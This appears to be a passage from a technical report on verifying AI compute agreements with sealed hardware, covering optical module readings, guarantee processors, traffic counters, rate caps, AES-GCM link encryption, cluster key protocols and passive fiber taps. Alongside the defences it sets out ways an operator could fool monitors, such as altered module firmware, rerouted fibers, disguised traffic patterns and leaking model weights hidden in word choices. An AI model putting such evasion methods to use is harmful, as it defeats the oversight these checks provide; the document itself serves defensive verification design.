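The meter is still useful for confirming that a port is unused. If an operator declares that only 12 of a switch's 144 ports are in use, photodiodes on the other 132 could check that those ports stay dark, at least at the wavelengths the photodiodes detect. A lit port's rated speed limits how much data it can carry, so an 800-gigabit-per-second port cannot carry more than 100 gigabytes per second in each direction. To measure how much of that capacity the operator used, the processor would need a fast receiver that corrects errors, reverses the scrambling and counts the blocks that are not idle.

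### The readings that optical modules report

Optical modules already contain optical power meters. The *Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS)* (2024), from the optical networking consortium OIF, defines the standard way to read them. The host (the switch or server that contains the module) reads numbered registers over a slow management connection, separate from the data lanes. For each lane, a module can report the optical power it sends and receives and the current through the laser.

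The optical readings come in steps of 0.1 microwatts, but the standard requires them to be accurate only to within 3 dB, or a factor of two. A beam of 1 milliwatt could therefore be reported as anything from 0.5 to 2 milliwatts. This is accurate enough to distinguish a lit lane from a dark one.

Some modules also report the signal-to-noise ratio, the number of blocks that error correction could not repair, and the fraction of bits that were wrong before correction. They typically calculate these over short intervals, such as 1 or 10 milliseconds. None of these measurements can be used to tell how busy the link is. The error fraction, for example, is the number of corrected bits divided by all the bits received, and an idle link delivers as many bits as a busy one.

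OIF added readings for co-packaged optics in the 2024 version, including the power arriving from external lasers. It also added commands for retrieving traffic statistics and authenticating a module. But a module that only restores symbols can't count packets, so the statistics would have to come from one that processes the traffic more fully.

All these values depend on the module's firmware, the software built into it. CMIS includes an optional procedure for the host to replace that firmware, possibly including the code that runs the DSP. The manufacturer decides which parts the host can update and what an update file contains. In a sealed-hardware scheme, the operator usually controls the host. If the operator can get the module to accept altered firmware, they can make a dark lane appear lit or an active lane appear dark. Authentication would help detect a counterfeit module, but a genuine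 module with altered firmware might still pass unless the check also covers the firmware.

The host's management software could also change the readings on their way to the guarantee processor. A photodiode wired directly to the guarantee processor avoids both problems. An attacker could falsify its readings only by changing the light or breaking into the enclosure.

Large operators already collect module readings in bulk. *Production Monitoring of Optics in Meta Datacenters* (John, He and colleagues) outlines how Meta monitors modules from introduction through the rest of their working lives, because one failed link can disrupt a training job across many accelerators. Such records could help a Verifier check a network's history for consistency. But Meta collects them to find faults on systems it controls, so records like these are weak evidence against a company that wants to cheat.

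### Places to count or read traffic

A guarantee processor needs access to the digital data to measure its volume or read its content, and the speed required depends greatly on the processor's location. An 800-gigabit-per-second network card carries up to 100 gigabytes per second in each direction. Nvidia gives the capacity of its Quantum-X switch as 115 terabits per second, 144 times that of the card. In a day at full speed, the card would send 8.6 million gigabytes and the switch 1.2 billion gigabytes.

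*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise treats the network between servers as easier to monitor than the connections between chips, partly because network equipment follows more open specifications. However, a monitor farther from the chips captures less of what they do, so its records may be less useful.

The table compares the main options. Its power figures for the converter come from the estimate in the next subsection.

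| Where the processor reads | Data rate | Delay and power | Cooperation needed | How an operator could deceive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block or chiplet in the accelerator | 900 GB/s for NVLink and about 3 TB/s for memory on an H100 | Very little room for delay; competes with the accelerator for space and power | The accelerator's designer | Exploit a flaw hidden in the proprietary design |
| Block in the switch chip | 14.4 TB/s in a Quantum-X switch | Very little room for delay; adds to the switch's power | The switch maker | Connect machines by a route that avoids the switch |
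| Network card | 100 GB/s | Little extra, since the card already processes packets | The card maker, or a company that can build a replacement | Use NVLink or another card; encrypt the data before it reaches the card |
| Direct memory access from an expansion slot | At most 128 GB/s on an H100, shared with the job | No delay on the network path, but takes capacity from the job; power of one added card | The accelerator maker has to permit access | Return the memory contents of a harmless job |
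| Management module | Low, mainly sensor readings | No delay on the network path; low power | The server maker | Falsify readings before they reach the module |
| Converter at the wall | 100 GB/s per port, or 14.4 TB/s for a whole switch | Tens of nanoseconds or more; 18 to 60 watts per interface, plus the monitor | Little, if the link follows a public standard | Open another path through the wall; encrypt the data first |

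A guarantee processor inside the accelerator might not require a new circuit. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, some of which manage the chip and have access to its memory controllers. New firmware could turn one of these into a guarantee processor. However, outsiders would find it hard to verify firmware on a proprietary chip, and attackers have bypassed firmware checks on other devices by disturbing the supply voltage at the moment of the check. A new circuit would be easier to audit, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that it could take one to four years to reach all the leading accelerator designs.

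Memory makers are another possible partner. Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add processing to the high-bandwidth memory next to the accelerator. A guarantee processor there could take snapshots of a job and recheck some of its calculations, and the same design might work with accelerators from several companies. It would have good access to the data but could not directly detect where a fiber leads.

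The network card is easier to change. Current cards have programmable processors, and Amazon's Nitro cards already isolate customers from one another on shared servers. Amazon is also replacing the standard network card in its NVL72 systems with its own. The obstacle, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge, is that large cloud companies have built their own systems for forming clusters and managing traffic. The companies could probably replace these systems with a guarantee version, but doing so would be costly.

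A third party could plug a device for direct memory access into one of the eight storage-drive slots in an NVL72 compute tray, if one is free. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read GPU memory this way, but its confidential-computing mode, which protects a job from the machine's owner, currently blocks them. On an H100, the device's connection could carry only about 4 percent of the data that moves between the chip and its memory, even if the job didn't use that connection at all. The device could therefore take snapshots of memory but not follow the computation continuously.

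The management module monitors a server's health. On recent machines it is a standard plug-in part, so a guarantee version would be relatively easy to install, and a fault in it would be less likely to interrupt the job. The module already receives information such as power use, and its designers might be able to give it access to GPU memory. Like any monitor off the data path, it is better suited to cross-checking an interlock than to replacing one.

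Petrie and Aarne also make a rough guess that owners would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations require it, and 20 percent if senior leaders strongly support it.

### Converting light back to electricity at the wall

A converter at the enclosure wall would restore the electrical signal that co-packaging removes. The fiber from the switch would end at a receiver inside the enclosure. A monitoring chip would count, record or block the packets, and a transmitter would send them out on a new fiber. Traffic in the other direction would follow the same route in reverse. The converter would also discard hidden variations in the original light, which a later section discusses.

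The clearest advantage is independence from the switch maker. Ethernet is a public standard, so several companies could build the converter and a Verifier could choose among them. A converter for Nvidia's proprietary NVLink would be much harder to build.

The drawback of a converter is the power it uses. By Nvidia's figures, co-packaging saves up to 21 watts per interface (from 30 to 9). A converter needs two optical interfaces, one facing the switch and one facing the outside. If both are ordinary pluggable modules, they add 60 watts, almost three times what co-packaging saved. If both are as efficient as Nvidia's co-packaged interface, they add 18 watts, or 86 percent of the saving. Neither total includes the monitoring chip's power.

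These are estimates, since nobody has published measurements of such a converter. The low figure is probably optimistic because it uses Nvidia's best case twice. Nvidia does not specify the speed of the interfaces in its comparison. If they run at 800 gigabits per second, converters for all 144 ports of a Quantum-X switch would draw 2.6 to 8.6 kilowatts. If they run at twice that speed, the totals halve but the percentages stay the same.

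A switch owner might tolerate this for security, but it would be much harder to justify for optical NVLink. A Blackwell GPU sends 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink in each direction, as much as nine 800-gigabit ports. Under the same assumption, converting all of it would take between 160 and 540 watts per GPU, compared with up to 1,200 watts for a B200 itself. Given that power draw, a guarantee circuit inside the accelerator's package would make more sense.

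A converter also delays the data. To correct errors, it must collect a complete block of 5,440 bits, which takes about 51 nanoseconds on a single lane of 106 gigabits per second (less if the sender spreads the block across several lanes). Holding a 4-kilobyte packet until it has fully arrived takes another 41 nanoseconds at 800 gigabits per second. The error correction itself and the inspection add more time. Light travels about 20 meters through fiber in 100 nanoseconds, so a fast converter would add about as much delay as using a somewhat longer cable.

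Designs that disguise the timing of packets are much slower. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose for the edge of a data center would hold packets in a buffer and release them on a fixed schedule. In one of their examples, the buffer holds 10 milliseconds of traffic. A chatbot user would hardly notice the delay, but accelerators that exchange results many times per second would spend much of their time waiting. Buffering that much traffic from a Quantum-X switch would take about 144 gigabytes of memory, compared with 125 megabytes for the 100-gigabit link in their example.

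### Counters, samples and rate caps

Once a circuit can recognize packets, a counter can measure traffic volume with the least hardware. It adds the length of each packet to a running total, and network cards and switches already keep such totals for every port. The counter needs a large register because, at 100 gigabytes per second, a 32-bit byte counter returns to zero about 23 times per second, whereas a 64-bit counter would last almost six years.

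A guarantee processor should keep its own count or read the register directly, because the operator's management software could report a different number. It can then compare totals across the cluster. If every machine is in a monitored enclosure, the total data sent should equal the total received, apart from packets lost on the way. The section on rerouted fibers covers what a mismatch might mean.

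Switches that compute complicate this comparison. Quantum-X switches can add up numbers from many accelerators and pass on only the result, so less data leaves than arrives. Nvidia rates this feature at 14.4 trillion operations per second. A Verifier would need to know when the feature was active. Petrie and Aarne would make such switches part of the guarantee system.

Sampling gives some information about content without storing everything. In the scheme that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes, network monitors record random samples of the data entering and leaving the accelerators. The operator must not be able to predict which packets the monitor will choose. If a fraction p of the records is false and the monitor checks k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

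1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would detect a false fraction of 0.1 percent with 96 percent probability. Rarer violations require more checks. If an operator hid one terabyte of stolen model weights in a day's traffic from a fully used 800-gigabit card, the weights would make up about 0.012 percent of the data. A 95 percent chance of catching at least one of their packets would then require about 26,000 samples. At 4 kilobytes each, the samples would total only about 100 megabytes.

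The harder part is recognizing a suspicious packet. The samples may be encrypted, and even unencrypted weights are long lists of numbers that resemble other data in a training job. The operator would have to show how each sampled packet fits the declared work, either from stored records or by repeating part of the calculation. For traffic at the edge of a data center, Cankaya and colleagues propose that the operator keep all the data, along with any keys needed to decrypt it. Keeping everything is far less practical for traffic between accelerators, where a single busy card can send 8.6 petabytes per day.

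A rate cap limits traffic volume instead of only measuring it. In a typical design, the interlock keeps a budget of bytes that refills at a fixed rate. Each packet uses some of the budget, and packets wait when the budget runs out. The cap therefore depends on the interlock's software and on traffic having no way around the interlock.

Operators can also limit the rate by building the network with fewer or slower links. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes dividing accelerators into small pods with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between them. Inspections and cameras would confirm the wiring. The paper rates this as highly feasible within one to two years. An operator might later replace pluggable optics with faster modules, while a co-packaged port's speed depends on hardware inside the package. However, a co-packaged switch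 has so many fast ports that inspectors would have to make sure the spare ones stay dark.

### What a byte count can establish about a workload

Rate caps rely on the difference in traffic between training and inference (using a finished model to answer requests). An inference server mainly sends text to users, while accelerators that train a model together must exchange large sets of numbers, including gradients (the corrections that each training step makes to the model's weights).

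Cankaya and colleagues assume that a GPU produces 2,000 tokens, or pieces of text, per second, and that sending each one separately adds about 200 bytes of formatting. A rack of 72 GPUs running inference would then send about 29 megabytes per second. If two racks instead train copies of the same 100-billion-parameter model and exchange their gradients after every step, at two bytes per parameter, each rack has to send about 200 gigabytes per step. A GB300 rack could do this in 0.03 seconds at full network speed. Under a cap of 100 megabytes per second, the same transfer would take 33 minutes, while the inference rack would still have more than three times the capacity it needs.

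A cap at this level would make ordinary training across racks impractical, but it would not affect training inside one rack, where the gradients travel over NVLink. It would also have less effect on training methods designed for slow connections, some of which exchange updates only once every few hundred steps. If each step takes 10 seconds and the racks exchange updates every 500 steps, they have 5,000 seconds to send the same 200 gigabytes, so the exchange could finish in the background under the cap. Even a cap of 29 megabytes per second, which leaves inference with no spare capacity, would make the run only about 40 percent longer, and compressing the updates could remove that delay too. It is less clear how well these methods work for the largest models, so a Verifier would have to base the cap on the best method it thinks the operator might have.

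The pattern of traffic over time adds some evidence about the workload. Ordinary training tends to produce regular bursts as each step finishes, and a counter that the processor reads every few milliseconds could record them. An operator can smooth out the bursts or add meaningless packets to imitate another workload, making a small job look large, but cannot send more data through the interlock than the counter records. A byte count is therefore better evidence of an upper limit on how much data left the enclosure than of what the machines were doing.

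A cluster that answers customers and one that generates text to train another model can send similar amounts of data, so traffic volume alone may not distinguish them. An operator can also hide information in ordinary answers, without increasing the volume, by choosing between words that the model considers almost equally suitable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token even if a Verifier later reruns the model to check its answers. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second in the worst case, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days.

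## Encrypting and authenticating data that leaves by fiber

Once data is on a fiber outside the enclosure, an operator or a thief can copy it, change it or send it somewhere else. The standard protection is encryption. A device inside the enclosure encrypts the data with a secret key and attaches a code that only a key holder could have computed. Someone who taps the fiber gets unreadable bits, and the receiver rejects altered data. On this argument, the fiber needs little physical protection, and it hardly matters whether the light starts in a pluggable module or in the chip's package.

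The argument has three premises:

- The secret keys stay inside intact enclosures.
- All the data that leaves an enclosure passes through the cipher (the circuit or program that encrypts it).
- Every device that receives a key is genuine and has a working guarantee processor.

If all three conditions hold, a thief cannot read model weights from the fiber, and an operator who connects the fiber to an undeclared machine gives that machine data it cannot use. Anyone can still cut the link. Encrypted traffic also still shows when and how much the devices communicate, which a later section covers. Encryption also stops an outside Verifier from reading the traffic.

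### How AES-GCM works

Most of the systems in this section use AES-GCM, a common form of authenticated encryption. The sender and receiver share a secret key K. For each message, the sender chooses a number N that it has never used with that key (a nonce) and divides the message into 16-byte blocks. If Pᵢ is the ith block, the encrypted block is

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES(K, N, i).

AES is a public procedure that turns the key, the nonce and the block number into 16 random-looking bytes. ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The receiver computes the same random-looking bytes and applies ⊕ again, which restores Pᵢ. The sender also combines all the encrypted blocks into a short tag, using a value derived from the key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if it differs from the one the sender sent.

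The random-looking bytes do not depend on the message, so a circuit can prepare them before the data arrives. Petrie and Aarne note that specialized hardware can therefore encrypt with almost no delay and send the tag afterwards.

If a sender encrypts two messages P and P′ with the same key and nonce, an eavesdropper can XOR the ciphertexts to get P ⊕ P′, and anyone who knows one message can then work out the other. A repeated nonce can also expose the secret value used to compute the authentication tags, which would let an attacker forge messages. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how Nvidia's GPUs avoid repeating nonces. Both ends keep a 96-bit counter that advances with each message, and the receiver uses its own counter instead of the number in the message. If an attacker resends a recorded message, the tag no longer matches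 because the receiver's counter has advanced.

The operator of sealed hardware controls its power supply, so the design also has to account for restarts. If the counter returned to zero while the key stayed the same, every nonce would repeat. Generating a new random key at each start prevents this, which is one reason a guarantee processor needs a secure source of random numbers.

### Testing the premises in a co-packaged device

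In a co-packaged device, data has to be encrypted before it reaches the optical engine, so the cipher and its keys must be inside the package, in the vendor's own silicon.

Today's co-packaged switches are an easier case because the network cards next to the accelerators can encrypt data before it reaches the switch. The switch then needs only the packet's address and never holds a key. Encryption has to move into the vendor's package only if the accelerator itself has optical ports, or if the operator chooses a method that decrypts and re-encrypts the data at every switch.

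A guarantee processor on the board could still generate the keys for such a package and load them into its cipher. The processor would then control which other devices can decrypt the chip's output, but only if the chip uses the keys as intended. A chip with a hidden backdoor could skip the cipher, encrypt with a second key that an attacker knows, or leak the supplied key through bits that are supposed to be random. A processor that only supplies keys would not detect any of this.

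Three hardware features would give the guarantee processor much more control: key storage that only it can write to, a data path with no route around the cipher, and an output that stays off until a key is present. These features are small enough to specify and audit separately from the rest of the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that manufacturers could publish the designs of dedicated guarantee blocks while keeping the surrounding accelerator secret. Their ideal interlock would also control the encryption hardware directly, while an easier version would only read the data and leave encryption to other circuits.

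The guarantee processor could also check the cipher's output. A splitter inside the enclosure wall would send a small part of the outgoing light to a receiver, and the processor would try to decrypt random packets with the keys it had issued. A packet that failed to decrypt would show that the chip had skipped the cipher or used another key. This check needs a fast receiver but only a slow processor, since it samples a tiny share of the traffic. It would not catch a key leaked a few bits at a time in valid packets.

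The second premise can also easily fail in existing products. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's GPUs apply AES-GCM to "all its ingress and egress paths". They also explain that in the multi-GPU mode for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, traffic between GPUs over NVLink remains unencrypted. Nvidia removed that encryption to improve performance. A Verifier would therefore have to check each path in the mode the operator uses.

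The third premise requires devices to have identities that outsiders can check. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that each Blackwell GPU has a private signing key, fused into the silicon at manufacture. The GPU signs a report of its configuration, and a verification service compares the report with a list of approved values. This procedure, called attestation, is good evidence for someone who trusts Nvidia. A rival government would also have to believe that nobody kept a copy of the keys at the factory. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threats that the system addresses, so the signing key still needs a tamper-evident enclosure around it. Attestation also does not prevent an operator from relaying traffic between two genuine devices, a problem covered in the section on rerouted fibers.

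Commercial link encryption also tends to give the keys to the wrong party for verification. It is designed to protect a customer (the tenant) from the data center's operator, so software the tenant controls usually manages the encryption. In a verification scheme, the tenant may be the Prover. If its software can issue keys to any machine, encryption keeps thieves out but doesn't stop the Prover from building an undeclared cluster. The guarantee processor would have to manage the keys instead.

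### Forming an encrypted cluster

Petrie and Aarne outline a protocol in which guarantee processors set up their own encrypted network. It uses two kinds of cryptography. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a device's public key, but only that device's private key can decrypt it. This is slow, so the devices use it only to exchange short session keys, which then encrypt the bulk data with AES-GCM. The protocol has seven steps:

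1. The operator declares a map of the cluster, which lists every pair of devices that may communicate and in which direction.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the map and lists the devices to which it must send data.
3. It obtains their public keys. In one version it asks an external governance system, which returns the keys with an approval certificate and can set limits on bandwidth or time. In the decentralized version, it looks them up in a local table.
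4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the cipher on its outgoing path.
5. It encrypts the session key with the public key of each approved receiver and sends it to them.
6. Each receiver decrypts the session keys it has been sent and can check that the senders have approval.
7. It loads the approved session keys into the cipher on its incoming path, and data can flow.

The external version is clearly better for verification, because devices would have to report the shape of every cluster before work started. It also reduces the number of slow public-key operations. If 1,024 devices all communicate with one another, step 5 requires more than a million separate encryptions. The decentralized version needs no permission, but its security depends on the table of public keys, which the manufacturer would normally supply. For an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne suggest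 that every party monitoring the factory publish its own copy of the table so that outsiders can compare them.

Control over session keys can also limit the size of a cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes pods in which each chip is allowed to connect only to others in the same pod. If the chips encrypt everything they send, a chip outside the pod gets no key and cannot usefully join, even if someone runs a fiber to it.

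In the seven-step protocol, each sender uses the same session key for all its receivers. AI training often involves sending the same data to many accelerators, and a shared key lets the sender encrypt it once. It also means the 1,024-device example needs 1,024 session keys, instead of the 1,047,552 it would need if every sender had a different key for every receiver.

Sharing one session key among all of a sender's receivers is a weakness because a key that can decrypt AES-GCM messages can also create them. If A sends data to B and C, an attacker who opens B's enclosure, extracts A's session key and has access to the fibers can read everything A sends to C and send C false data that appears to come from A. In the 1,024-device cluster, one opened device would expose the traffic of all 1,024. With a separate key for each pair and direction, it would expose only that device's own 2,046 connections,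 or 0.2 percent of the total.

To limit forgery, Petrie and Aarne propose that each sender occasionally sign a summary of its recent messages with its private key, which it never shares. C could discover the false data by comparing the signed summary with what it received, but only after the data had arrived. If a sender signs once per millisecond on a link of 100 gigabytes per second, up to 100 megabytes could arrive before C detects a problem. Lost packets also complicate the comparison, and signatures don't stop B's attacker from reading A's messages to C.

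A full design would need to close at least two other gaps in the outline. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, so step 5 does not prove who sent the session key. The sender would have to sign it. The receivers' private keys are also permanent, so a thief could record encrypted traffic for a year, open one device, use its private key to recover the session keys it had received, and decrypt the recordings. Temporary keys that both sides delete after use would prevent this. Nvidia's driver and GPU already agree on session keys through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which can use such temporary keys.

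Removing a device from the cluster also takes some work, because every sender whose key it holds must issue a new key to the remaining receivers. Products may not support this smoothly. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur describes automatic key replacement, but Nvidia's notes for the 580 driver list key rotation as unsupported in Blackwell's single-GPU mode.

### What the encryption costs

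Petrie and Aarne estimate the computing power that AES-GCM would need. With a 256-bit key, AES applies about four operations to the data in each of 14 rounds, or roughly 50 operations per byte. The tag adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit integer operations per second, so encrypting all its NVLink traffic would take

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4 percent

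of its computing power, which they round to 3 percent. The table extends the method to a Quantum-X switch.

| Traffic | Data rate | Operations per second | Compared with one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100's PCIe connection | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5% |
| H100's NVLink connection | 900 GB/s | 6.8 × 10¹³ | 3.4% |
| H100's memory | 3,000 GB/s | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 11% |
| Quantum-X switch, one direction | 14,400 GB/s | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 55% |

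The published calculation for PCIe mistakenly reuses the memory bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes per second. The correct rate of 128 gigabytes per second gives the 0.5 percent that Petrie and Aarne state.

A switch that decrypts and re-encrypts every packet would need twice the amount in the table, or slightly more than a whole H100, while one that forwards packets without decrypting them would need none.

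These percentages are a poor guide to how much hardware dedicated circuits would need. Most of an H100's integer operations are multiplications and additions in matrix units, which are badly suited to AES. A dedicated circuit can lay out the 14 rounds one after another, like stations on an assembly line, and finish a 16-byte block every clock cycle. One step in each round only rearranges bytes, so it needs only wiring. At one billion cycles per second, such a circuit encrypts 16 gigabytes per second, and seven of them could handle one direction of an 800-gigabit port.

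Software encryption is much less efficient. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) put the limit for one server processor core at 13.9 gigabytes per second, even with built-in AES instructions. Encrypting one direction of a Quantum-X switch would take more than 1,000 such cores. Secure-IC's *UALinkSec ENGINE* describes an AES-GCM circuit design that chipmakers can build into their own products and that runs at up to 800 gigabits per second. Public figures for the power and area of these circuits at switch speeds are hard to find, so the 55 percent in the table should not be read as an estimate of the switch's extra power use.

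Blackwell GPUs have dedicated encryption circuits for NVLink, so researchers can measure how encryption affects real links. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the same jobs on a server with eight B200 GPUs, with Nvidia's confidential-computing mode on and off. With the mode on, direct copies between GPUs lost 11 to 18 percent of their bandwidth. In a test of all-reduce, the operation that adds up gradients across GPUs, the rate fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. That is a 16 percent loss, though the paper lists it as 10 percent.

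The delay for a small write from one GPU to another rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds, an increase about equal to the delay that two kilometers of fiber would add. Since AES hardware can prepare its random-looking bytes in advance, much of the added delay probably comes from other parts of the confidential mode.

The effect on a whole job depends on how much time it spends communicating. Asad and Grunseid found that a well-configured inference server lost about 1 to 3 percent of its throughput, while training on eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13 percent. They attribute all of the training slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs. Poorly configured inference software lost 30 to 40 percent of its throughput, mainly because each instruction to the GPU takes longer in this mode, a delay unrelated to encrypting links between accelerators.

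Other measurements agree on inference but are less favorable for training. Nvidia reports losses of 1 to 7.5 percent for inference on its newer B300. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, reports that training on Blackwell slowed by 18 to 32 percent. All three sources have a commercial interest in the technology, which makes their poor training results more credible than their best inference results. Even an 18 percent slowdown is well above the 5 percent extra cost that Petrie and Aarne guess owners would accept under regulation.

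None of these tests included fiber between racks. Asad and Grunseid measured a single server and excluded network links, so the overhead of encrypting a large cluster's optical network under the same conditions has not been measured.

### Authenticating a random sample

If an interlock lacks the power to encrypt all the traffic, it can authenticate a random share of it. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which the sender gives the receiver a secret key and a secret random seed. The seed determines which blocks of data carry a real tag. For example, the sender might repeatedly choose a random number between 0 and 2N and skip that many blocks before tagging the next one. The skipped blocks carry fake tags that look the same to an outsider. The receiver checks a random selection of the real tags.

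Suppose that the receiver ends up checking a fraction p of all blocks, and an attacker alters k blocks without knowing which ones it will check. The probability that all k alterations escape is approximately

(1 − p)ᵏ.

If the sender tags one block in ten and the receiver checks one in ten of those, p is 1 percent.

| Blocks altered | 10% checked | 1% checked | 0.1% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
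| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.004% | 37% |

The scheme is therefore good at detecting large substitutions. An operator who replaced a terabyte of data in 4-kilobyte blocks would alter about 250 million of them, and the receiver would almost certainly detect at least one. But a single altered block that changed a reported FLOP count would have a 99 percent chance of escaping detection at p = 1 percent. Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating such high-priority blocks.

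The attacker must also be unable to learn which blocks can be altered without detection. If the encryption circuit drew power only when it produced a real tag, someone could measure the power and alter the other blocks. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would keep the circuit running all the time. An attacker might also use a spare guarantee device to test whether a particular alteration triggers a response. This test is less reliable if the receiver selects blocks at random, or if traffic is slowed at unpredictable times after a mismatch instead of immediately.

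With sampling, the work is roughly proportional to the share of blocks tagged, but the data stays readable. A thief with a tap could copy the weights without altering anything, so sampling suits only links where the Verifier cares about false records and nobody needs secrecy. There has also been less reason to use it since 2025, because network cards and Blackwell GPUs now have circuits that can encrypt all their traffic.

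### Switches that add up data in transit

A switch can forward encrypted packets without a key, but SHARP, the feature that lets Nvidia's Quantum-X switches add numbers, needs unencrypted numbers. AES-GCM does not preserve sums, so adding two encrypted gradients gives a meaningless result. The switch must therefore decrypt the incoming numbers, add them, and encrypt the total.

For this reason, Petrie and Aarne would treat these switches as full members of the encrypted cluster. This makes the switch an attractive target, because it holds the session key of every accelerator whose data it adds, and its chip holds the gradients in readable form. An attacker who compromised it could also change the totals and send them on with valid tags. The switch would need an enclosure at least as strong as the accelerators', and if its optics were co-packaged, its decryption circuits would have to be in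 the vendor's silicon.

An operator who doesn't want to trust the switch could turn the feature off and let the accelerators do the addition. In a common method, n accelerators pass partial sums around a ring, and each sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of its gradients. With 72 accelerators, that is 1.97 times the size. An accelerator that relies on the switch sends its gradients only once, so turning the feature off would nearly double the outgoing traffic for this operation.

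Copying data is easier to combine with encryption. If a sender uses one key for all its receivers, as in the protocol above, a switch can duplicate an encrypted packet without reading it. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode in Nvidia's current system blocks even multicast, the feature that lets an NVLink switch copy one message to many GPUs.

### Link encryption available in 2026

Some methods encrypt each cable separately, and others protect data all the way between accelerators or their network cards. The difference matters for a co-packaged switch, because encrypting each cable separately requires a cipher inside the switch.

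| Method | What it protects | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Each Ethernet cable separately | Established standard; ciphers can reach terabit speeds |
| PSP | Traffic between network cards | Open protocol from Google |
| Ultra Ethernet (TSS) | Traffic between network endpoints | Specification published in June 2025 |
| UALink (UALinkSec) | Traffic between accelerators, through the switch | Specification and circuit designs available |
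| NVLink in confidential mode | Traffic between up to eight Blackwell GPUs | In use; measured losses of 11 to 18 percent in copy bandwidth |
| InfiniBand | Little public documentation of built-in encryption | Needs separate confirmation from the vendor |

Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* explains that MACsec mainly protects direct port-to-port connections. MACsec can run at terabit speeds but lacks features that large AI networks need. Because each switch decrypts the traffic, a Verifier who relied on MACsec would have to trust every switch on the path. PSP avoids this by keeping the data encrypted between the network cards. A Broadcom (2026) presentation on Ethernet for AI lists both as options for scale-up and scale-out networks.

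Ultra Ethernet is an industry effort to adapt Ethernet for AI and scientific computing. Its Transport Security Sublayer, or TSS, borrows ideas from PSP, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* contrasts it with older encryption that lacks information about which job traffic belongs to. Tying encryption to a job suits a guarantee processor, which could issue keys for one declared job at a time. According to heise online's *Ultra Ethernet is ready*, connections use AES-GCM by default and reject repeated messages. They can also use group keys, which require all members of a group to trust each other. Group keys have the same weakness as flexHEG's shared sender keys, because one compromised member can read the group's traffic and may be able to impersonate the rest.

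UALink is an open alternative to NVLink for scale-up networks. Its designers left security out at first and, according to Synopsys' *Securing UALink*, added it from draft version 0.7. *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025) describes encryption from one accelerator to another through the switch, which protects against devices placed on the cable to read or change traffic. However, the encryption works only "when enabled", authentication is optional, and tenant-controlled software configures both. A guarantee scheme would need to make both mandatory and move their configuration to the guarantee processor. The specification also assumes cables shorter than four meters, so it is aimed at adjacent racks.

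Nvidia enabled Blackwell's NVLink encryption through a driver update. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user first reported that NVLink did not appear in confidential mode, then confirmed that an eight-GPU B200 server worked with the 590 driver. Nvidia also gives eight GPUs as the limit for the B300, so this mode does not cover a whole rack of 72. For the next generation, Nvidia promises in *Confidential AI Solutions* to protect all 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs of a Vera Rubin NVL72, which would cover the copper links inside the rack. Independent measurements are still needed to determine whether training loses more or less performance at that scale than on eight GPUs.

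The lack of clear public documentation for InfiniBand matters because Lambda's cluster, the largest known co-packaged installation, uses it. InfiniBand packets carry "partition keys", but these are readable labels that identify a packet's group and don't encrypt anything. An operator could instead encrypt the data in the GPU before it reaches the network card. By the method above, encrypting 100 gigabytes per second this way would use about 0.4 percent of an H100's operations, though the real share could be much higher because the matrix units cannot run AES efficiently. Petrie and Aarne mention this kind of software encryption, but say it still needs a safe way to get the keys into the GPU.

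## Passive taps that let a verifier watch the fibers from outside

A Verifier could copy the light on an accelerator's outgoing fibers instead of putting a processor next to the chip. A passive tap is a splitter that sends most of the light to its destination and the rest to a second receiver. It has no power supply, software or keys, and it works with both pluggable modules and co-packaged engines. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) gives the most detailed case for using such taps to verify AI data centers.

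Taps are appealing largely because they can be deployed quickly. Technicians can add them to existing data centers, whereas accelerators with built-in guarantee processors would need years to replace older chips. Taps also avoid the need for a processor that two rival governments both trust. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya advises the field to put much less effort into such processors. He notes that researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the impurities in the silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have also spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust for inspecting nuclear weapons, and in his view they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together, and inspectors from both sides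 can examine it under a microscope.

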